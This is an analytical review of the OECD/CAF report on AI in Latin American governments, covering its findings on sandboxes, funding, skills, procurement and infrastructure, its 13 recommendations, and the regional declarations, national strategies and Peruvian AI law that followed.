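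### Room for experiments

Testing a system on a small scale can reveal technical faults and public objections before many people depend on it. Several governments had general innovation laboratories, such as LABgobar in Argentina, GNova in Brazil and Laboratorio de Gobierno in Chile. Most planned AI laboratories did not yet exist. Six agencies, including Chile's, said they had no guidance or mechanism specifically for experimenting with AI. The Dominican Republic and Panama said they had one, but OECD/CAF found no examples.

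Colombia had a working data sandbox, a supervised space where public bodies could test ways of analysing large amounts of data. It worked as follows:

1. A public body formed a team of two to six people and applied with a plan and expected results.
2. The technology ministry judged the proposal and, if there was room, admitted the team.
3. The team ran its pilot for one to four months with guidance from the sandbox's staff.
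4. Both groups checked the results and published them on the open data portal so that other agencies could reuse the data and algorithms.
5. The team left and made room for another project.

Publishing the results is especially useful when they include failures, because other agencies can then avoid repeating them. OECD/CAF thought the sandbox could be used for AI, but the description they had did not mention AI.

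The OECD and CAF also said that Argentina had developed an AI Innovation Lab "as called for" in its national strategy. The lab they describe is IALAB, the university group that helped build Prometea in 2017. The strategy dates from 2019, so it can hardly have led to the lab's creation.

The OECD later found that rigid audits and a legalistic culture discouraged officials in the region from taking risks, even in small trials. Setting up new laboratories would not be enough to remove this obstacle.

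### Deciding whether a problem needs AI

Senior officials told OECD/CAF repeatedly that they found it hard to start from a problem and only then choose a technology. Chilean officials said that confusion about what some technologies do had led agencies to use unsuitable ones. OECD/CAF recommend three questions from the consulting firm Deloitte:

- **Is it viable?** Can the technology do the job, given its limits?
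- **Is it valuable?** Would automation benefit the public and the agency enough to justify it, and would the results be fair?
- **Is it vital?** Would the proposed solution be unworkable without AI?

The third question would probably have ruled out Predpol in Uruguay, since the police already had statistical reports that worked about as well. Taken literally, however, it would also rule out many useful systems, such as Prometea, since prosecutors in Buenos Aires could write routine documents without it, only more slowly. A more sensible question would be whether AI is clearly better than the simplest alternative.

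Only Colombia had guidance on choosing a solution. Its handbook on emerging technologies tells officials to define the need, compare the options and weigh the expected benefit against the effort. More than 8,000 people had also taken a course on defining problems, which the government developed with the software company SAP. Uruguay had promised similar guidance in its strategy. The Dominican Republic said it had some, but OECD/CAF could not find it.

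### Anticipatory innovation governance

Anticipatory innovation governance is the OECD's term for exploring possible futures and acting on them before they arrive. Officials look for early signs of change, consider several ways events could develop, test responses on a small scale and keep more than one option open, without having to predict which future will happen. The argument for this approach is that companies or other countries may make the important choices while a government waits for certainty.

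A few agencies believed that their public service was ready for disruptive technologies. OECD/CAF found some relevant plans, including a "Future Team" in Chile's action plan that would develop ways to prepare for new technologies. Brazil's Centre for Management and Strategic Studies already had a mandate to study possible futures.

According to the OECD, practically no government in the world was mature in this area, so the region's weak results show little about how it compared with others. OECD/CAF also admit that it is hard to convince leaders that the approach works, and they give no example of a government that made a better decision about AI because of it. The need was still real, since ChatGPT appeared eight months after the report, and in 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on a judge's use of it.

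### Funding

Most AI projects drew on the ordinary technology budgets of individual institutions. With this arrangement, everyday needs such as urgent repairs can easily take money from experiments, and separate agencies may pay for the same work twice. OECD/CAF therefore favour dedicated or central funds, which were rare in the region.

Colombia again had the most developed funding arrangements. Besides the money in its AI strategy, it had a digital transformation programme worth about USD 5.2 billion. The programme was mainly meant to connect low-income households to the internet and improve citizens' dealings with public bodies, and AI was only one of many things it could pay for.

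Spain, by comparison, had set aside EUR 100 million for AI in the public sector. CAF had invited its member countries to propose data and AI projects and received 89 proposals from 11 countries, but had so far awarded only about USD 800,000 in grants. This suggests that there were many more ideas than funds, though it is unclear how many of the ideas were good.

### Staff skills

Senior leaders and managers need to understand AI, not just specialists. Leaders have to know what kinds of problem it can solve, and managers have to negotiate contracts and judge whether a supplier's system suits its purpose. In the survey, only the Dominican Republic and Uruguay agreed that their public servants understood AI and its limits. Most governments said improving digital skills was a high priority.

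Training was the usual response. Colombia offered online courses on AI and digital transformation to more than 25,000 people in 2019, with 12,000 places for people who wanted to become AI professionals. IALAB's programme, for which CAF funded scholarships, had attracted more than 15,000 participants from across the region. Both totals include people outside government, and neither measures how many officials could do their jobs better afterwards.

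OECD/CAF found much less effort to recruit specialists. Brazil had simplified hiring for about 400 temporary digital staff, and Argentina offered better-paid temporary contracts to narrow the gap with private salaries. Temporary staff can get a project started, but when their contracts end, the agency may lose the people who understand the system.

According to the OECD, most governments in the region had frameworks describing the digital skills they needed by 2023, but none had a coordinated approach to recruiting digital talent across government. The World Bank's *Data for Better Governance* (2024) found that public administrations often had valuable data but frequently failed to analyse it for decisions. A shortage of skills therefore remains a problem even where the data exist.

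### Partnerships and procurement

Governments can also get expertise from companies, universities and civil society. Of the 13 agencies that answered the survey, nine said that public bodies involved all three in designing and developing services. Chile's entry was blank, probably because of a missing answer rather than a lack of outside involvement. OECD/CAF suggest elsewhere that Chile could guide other countries on using outside expertise, and another of their tables shows that Chile used design sessions and focus groups.

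Governments consulted outsiders much more often than they formed lasting partnerships with them. Chile's Data Observatory, a non-profit founded in 2020, came closest to a permanent partnership. It brings together government, universities, industry and civil society to publish datasets of global value, build tools for analysing them and train people to use them. One of its projects uses AI to study effects of climate change such as desertification.

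Countries also worked together on a smaller scale. Uruguay's digital agency started IA-CKATÓN, a competition for ideas on using AI in public services, and five other countries joined. Each chose a national winner to compete in a regional final.

Buying AI is difficult because the market is young and officials may not know exactly what they need when they invite bids. OECD/CAF found no procurement process in the region designed for AI. They recommend Canada's approach, a list of 73 suppliers prequalified for their competence in AI and its ethics. The lowest of the list's three bands had easier requirements so that small companies could qualify. Such a list saves agencies time, but they still have to check whether a particular product works. The OECD found in 2023 that innovative ways of buying digital services remained an exception in the region, even where the law allowed them.

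### Infrastructure

Old government computers often lack the computing power, storage and access to data in other systems that AI needs. OECD/CAF considered infrastructure a relative strength of the region. Seven of the 13 governments that answered the survey had all five kinds of shared resource it covered: data centres or similar infrastructure, cloud services, a common data architecture, a framework for exchanging data, and shared technology services such as joint software development. The seven were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Panama, Paraguay and Uruguay.

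This result reflects availability rather than use. Uruguay's presidential cloud was clearly in use, hosting more than 3,500 virtual machines (separate computers simulated on shared hardware). In Panama, only ten public bodies were using the new data exchange platform. Costa Rica was counted as having shared cloud services, but OECD/CAF found no evidence that it had built or provided them.

The survey also did not measure whether the shared systems had enough computing power to train or run large AI models. An agency could have a good government cloud for its website and records and still have to rent computing power for AI from a private company. In that case, it is important to follow OECD/CAF's advice on cloud contracts, which is to settle who owns the data, how the government can end the contract and how easily it can change supplier.

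## The 13 recommendations and what governments did next

The OECD and CAF report ends with 13 recommendations to the region's national governments, most with several sub-points. The table lists them in shortened form, grouped by subject, with their original numbers.

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Regional co-operation | **1.** Explore a joint regional strategy and roadmap for AI in the public sector. **4.** Explore joint AI projects. |
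| National strategies and their execution | **2.** Adopt a national strategy for AI in the public sector. **5.** Support AI in provinces and cities. **6.** Turn commitments into working projects. **7.** Make strategies and projects last. |
| Data | **3.** Adopt a data strategy for the public sector. |
| Ethics | **8.** Implement the OECD AI Principles and write a national ethical framework. **9.** Attend to the conditions for trustworthy AI described in earlier chapters. |
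| Leadership and foresight | **10.** Provide lasting leadership, centrally and in each institution. **11.** Use anticipatory innovation governance. **12.** Attend to the governance matters described in earlier chapters. |
| Resources | **13.** Attend to the enablers described in earlier chapters. |

OECD/CAF based the recommendations on the view that governments had made good progress in planning and trying out AI, but needed safeguards, governance and resources before they could build much on it. They admit that the number of things to consider "may seem overwhelming", but they argue that other governments have found approaches that suit their circumstances, and that even countries with little capacity could gain from AI.

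### A regional strategy built on national strengths

The case for a regional strategy is that the 17 countries were good at different things, so each could contribute what it did best. OECD/CAF suggest that governments proceed roughly as follows:

1. They choose a forum, such as the GEALC Network, which connects the region's digital government agencies.
2. They consider asking the OECD, CAF or the Inter-American Development Bank to co-ordinate the work.
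3. Each participating government commits to a deadline for its own national strategy.
4. They keep the shared goals general enough for every country to adapt.
5. After publishing the strategy, they monitor progress together and keep a record of how public bodies use AI.

Under Recommendation 4, governments would pick problems that benefit from work across borders, and the stronger countries on each topic would share what they had learned. Countries with less capacity would put more money and staff into their weak areas. Where no country in the region was strong, governments could buy expertise or work with international organisations.

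This would suit small countries, which could adapt a tested system more cheaply than they could develop one. But the stronger countries would get little in return for their time under the chapter's proposal. The chapter also relies on the ratings to decide which countries should teach which others, and some of the ethics ratings are a poor guide because countries that adhere to the OECD AI Principles automatically receive a minimum rating.

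### National plans, ethics and leadership

OECD and CAF advise governments not to wait for a regional strategy before writing their own AI strategies. They recommend including all six features they looked for in existing strategies, from specific actions to funding, and doing the same in data strategies. They qualify this advice with "as appropriate", so governments can omit some features.

In Recommendation 5, the OECD and CAF argue that local governments are closer to citizens and their needs. They suggest AI hubs in cities and ask governments to consider how ethical principles and tools could apply locally. Local application is important because a city's prosecutors ran Prometea and the province of Salta ran the predictions about teenagers, so national rules that applied only to ministries would not have covered either.

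OECD and CAF recommend changes in legislation and culture to make strategies last. A new president can drop a plan more easily than a law, as Mexico's lapsed strategy illustrates. But a law is harder to correct when the technology changes, so they want new laws to be flexible and leave room for experiments.

The OECD and CAF invite countries that have not yet adhered to the OECD AI Principles to do so, and ask all governments to consider practical ethical tools such as impact assessments. Governments should also weigh alternatives to AI. The two organizations recommend appointing a Chief Data Officer for the government and one for each major public body, and making sure that these officers understand AI or work closely with people who do.

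Recommendations 9, 12 and 13 mainly refer back to earlier chapters. Together they cover most of the topics on which OECD/CAF had rated countries, from bias to infrastructure. A government can use them as a checklist, but they give no order of priority, so they don't help an agency that can afford either two data specialists or better servers choose between them.

### The recommendations against the six tests

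The 13 recommendations would do poorly on the tests that OECD/CAF applied to national strategies. A few sub-points, such as appointing a Chief Data Officer, are specific enough to check. Many others ask governments to "explore" something or ensure "a solid focus" on it, which a government could claim to have done after doing very little.

In the recommendations, OECD and CAF nearly always leave national governments to choose the responsible body. They give no cost estimates or dates, though they ask governments to set dates. On checking progress, they advise only that governments monitor themselves, and they do not commit to a follow-up review.

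An advisory report to 17 sovereign states arguably could not set deadlines, assign work or commit funding. The OECD and CAF had no authority over any ministry or its budget, and only four of the 17 countries were OECD members. A deadline that suited Colombia would have been unrealistic for Bolivia. By contrast, a government that writes a national strategy can assign the work and pay for it.

This is a good defence of the missing budgets and deadlines, but the OECD and CAF could have set a date for a follow-up assessment, suggested a first step for each of the five country groups, or given the typical cost of a small data team, all of which were within their control. As a development bank, CAF could also have said which recommendations it was willing to finance.

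Several recommendations direct governments to the OECD's own products, including its AI principles, its framework for public sector data, its work on anticipatory governance and its online policy observatory. UNESCO had adopted its own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, four months before the report came out, but the chapter does not discuss which standard would suit the region better. The region's ministers chose UNESCO's when they began to work together on AI.

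### Regional summits since 2023

Ministers and senior officials from the region met in Santiago in October 2023 and adopted the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023). They set up a working group that was meant to lead to an intergovernmental council on AI, and elected Chile to head it. They used UNESCO's Recommendation as their ethical framework, and UNESCO and CAF gave the meeting technical and financial support.

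Colombia held another ministerial meeting in Cartagena in August 2024. According to its technology ministry, MinTIC (2024), representatives of 17 countries attended and supported the process begun in Santiago. Only 11 of those countries were among the 17 in the OECD/CAF study. The ministry did not list the other six: Barbados, Bolivia, Jamaica, Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela.

The first regional roadmap followed in October 2024, when a second summit approved the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024). It has five priority areas:

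- governance and regulation
- talent and the future of work
- protection of vulnerable groups
- the environment and climate change
- infrastructure

The ministers affirmed each country's right to set its own policies, transferred leadership of the working group from Chile to Uruguay, and agreed to meet every year. The third summit was scheduled for 2 and 3 October 2025, according to Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025), but took place on 25 and 26 June 2026.

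At that summit, governments approved the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) and a second roadmap, for 2026 and 2027. The new roadmap keeps the five areas, and governments have 12 months to carry it out. The planned outputs include a regional group of specialists on disinformation, a guide to responding to disinformation incidents, an open online course on gender and AI, a regional standard for data infrastructure, and workshops on data sandboxes. The working group became a permanent body that monitors the roadmap.

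More than 20 countries took part, SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told the outlet that success is best measured by how many countries turn the commitments into concrete policies, rather than by how many documents they produce. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay who did not attend, welcomed the work on disinformation but criticised the absence of the word "sovereignty". The ministers had included digital sovereignty among their aims in Montevideo two years earlier.

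These roadmaps share several features with the regional strategy that OECD/CAF proposed. Governments wrote them together, kept control of their own policies, received help from CAF and created a body to monitor progress. The second roadmap also has a time limit and a list of outputs, which the 13 recommendations lack.

The main difference is that OECD/CAF proposed a strategy for AI inside government, while the roadmaps concern AI in society as a whole. The data standard and the sandbox workshops could help public bodies use AI, but the course on gender and the group on disinformation have other purposes. Neither the Santiago nor the Montevideo declaration sets a deadline for national strategies, although a deadline was one of the more useful parts of the OECD/CAF proposal.

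Governments also did not make GEALC the main forum, though they agreed in Montevideo to co-ordinate with it. At its annual meeting in October 2025, the network focused on cross-border digital services, cybersecurity and data, according to vLex's *Países miembros de red interamericana de gobierno digital impulsan servicios digitales transfronterizos* (2025). The Dominican Republic, which chairs GEALC in 2026, planned a ministerial meeting for October or November with responsible AI use on the agenda, according to Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic selected to host and lead GEALC Network in 2026* (2025).

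In 2023, the Latin American Centre for Development Administration (CLAD), an intergovernmental body that works on public administration, drew up an Ibero-American Charter on Artificial Intelligence that is closer in subject to the OECD/CAF proposal. In a foreword to Campos Ríos (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and public policy in Latin America and the Caribbean*, CLAD's secretary general, Conrado Ramos, describes the charter as a step towards common guidelines for using AI in public administrations.

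Latam-GPT, an open language model trained on data from the region, is probably the best example of countries working on a joint project. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence leads its development, and countries including Peru and Brazil take part. This largely follows the OECD/CAF suggestion that countries with strong research centres lead on technical tasks. The model is general-purpose, so public bodies would still have to build and test their own services with it.

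### Colombia's 2025 policy and other national strategies

On 14 February 2025, Colombia's government approved a policy devoted to AI, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), to replace its 2019 strategy. The policy contains 106 actions to be carried out by 2030, at a cost of about 479 billion pesos, or roughly USD 115 million at the time. That averages about USD 1 million per action, which is modest for goals such as better computing infrastructure.

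The policy does well on the OECD/CAF tests. It has an action and monitoring plan and a chapter on funding, and it assigns tasks to named bodies, usually with a year:

| Body | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Department of the Presidency | Define and apply a governance model for AI, then give it legal form | 2025 |
| Administrative Department of the Presidency | Design a plan for stronger AI infrastructure in the public sector | 2027 |
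| Ministry of Labour | Design and apply a strategy to protect workers affected by automation | 2030 |

Some tasks have no date in the list of recommendations, including guidelines for the safe and responsible use of AI by public bodies.

In 2022, the OECD and CAF considered Colombia a regional leader with a well-developed ethical framework. The Colombian government's own assessment three years later was more critical. CONPES found weaknesses in how the country governed AI, too little capacity to check whether anyone was applying the ethical principles, and little use of AI in public bodies. Colombia could have these problems and still lead the region, but they suggest that its many frameworks and dashboards had achieved less than intended.

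Colombia is also a useful case for the advice on continuity. Iván Duque's government produced the 2019 strategy, and the government of Gustavo Petro, a political opponent, produced the 2025 policy. Petro's government described the earlier strategy as progress and built on it. In July 2026, *Diagnóstico sobre la Contratación Pública de Soluciones Tecnológicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a study of how public bodies buy AI by the national procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, still drew on the new policy. The policy will need the support of later governments to last until 2030.

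The Dominican Republic published a national AI strategy in 2023, and Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica and Uruguay issued new or revised plans in 2024. Peru, which had only a draft when the OECD and CAF assessed it, now has a strategy for 2026 to 2030, according to the OECD policy database's entry on the *Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley N. 31814*.

Funding remains the most common gap. In *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público*, a technical note for the Inter-American Development Bank, Martorell and Porrúa (2026) write that only a minority of the region's countries with AI strategies have given them resources or detailed plans. They borrow a phrase from the 2025 Latin American AI Index, "mucho plan y poca acción" (much planning and little action). OECD/CAF had found a funding mechanism only in Colombia's strategy, so governments seem to have followed the advice to write strategies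 more readily than the advice to fund them.

### Peru's AI law and the bills elsewhere

CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression in Buenos Aires, describes Peru as the first country in Latin America with a specific legal framework for AI. Peru's Congress passed Law 31814 in 2023. The government issued the detailed rules in a supreme decree (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025), and they came into force on 22 January 2026.

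The regulation applies to public bodies, state companies, and private and civil society organisations that belong to the national digital transformation system. It exempts personal use, and also national defence and security if the systems respect certain principles, including non-discrimination and accountability. People must be able to correct, change or stop an AI system, and those who develop or use one must answer for its effects.

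The digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office supervises all this. It can issue standards and binding interpretations of the rules. By the end of March each year, it must report to a congressional committee on progress with AI services and the national strategy. Institutions and sectors have one to four years to comply, according to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a law firm's summary.

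The regulation therefore names a responsible body, sets deadlines and requires progress reports. Funding is again its weak point. Public bodies must pay for compliance from their existing budgets, so a small municipality may find it hard to assess its systems properly.

Enforcement is also limited. If the secretariat finds a violation, it informs the responsible authorities, which decide what to do. A bill published by Peru's Congress would state explicitly that violations of the AI law can be inspected and punished under the rules for each sector.

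Brazil's Senate has approved a broader AI bill, Bill 2338 of 2023, but Martorell and Porrúa report that it is still before Congress. Chile and Colombia are also discussing bills. Martorell and Porrúa warn that the region sometimes puts debates about regulation ahead of practical action. They think governments need clear rules but should also allow supervised trials, which is close to what the OECD and CAF advised in 2022.

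### Evidence of the report's influence

Many of these policies match the recommendations, but the report did not necessarily prompt them. Governments had other reasons to adopt them. ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject almost everywhere, and UNESCO, CLAD and the Inter-American Development Bank were also giving advice, much of it similar.

The official documents contain little sign of a direct link between the report and what governments did next. In the Santiago and Montevideo declarations, ministers thanked CAF but did not mention the OECD or the 2022 report. The bibliography of Colombia's 2025 policy lists several OECD publications and a 2024 practical guide by CAF, but not the joint report. In the preamble to its AI regulation, Peru's government cites Peruvian laws and two public consultations.

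There is better evidence for the influence of the OECD's standards. Peru's regulation defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD's current definition, though the drafters could have taken the wording from another law that follows that definition. The Colombian government's guide for public bodies, *Uso responsable de la IA*, lists the OECD AI Principles first among its international references. Colombia had adhered to the Principles before the 2022 report, so it did not learn of them from the report.

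The recommendations most likely reached governments through CAF's later work. CAF co-organised the summits, helped its member countries design AI policies and published the 2024 guide, which explains how to write such policies and develop the "enablers" they need. Recommendation 13 is also about enablers. In Montevideo, the ministers praised the guide as useful.

Even here, the joint report is hard to separate from CAF's other work. CAF published its own regional report on AI in September 2021, and its later policy brief, *Uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, draws its findings and recommendations from the 2021 report. Officials may still have used the 2022 report without citing it. They had answered its survey and commented on two drafts, so some of them knew its advice before it was published.
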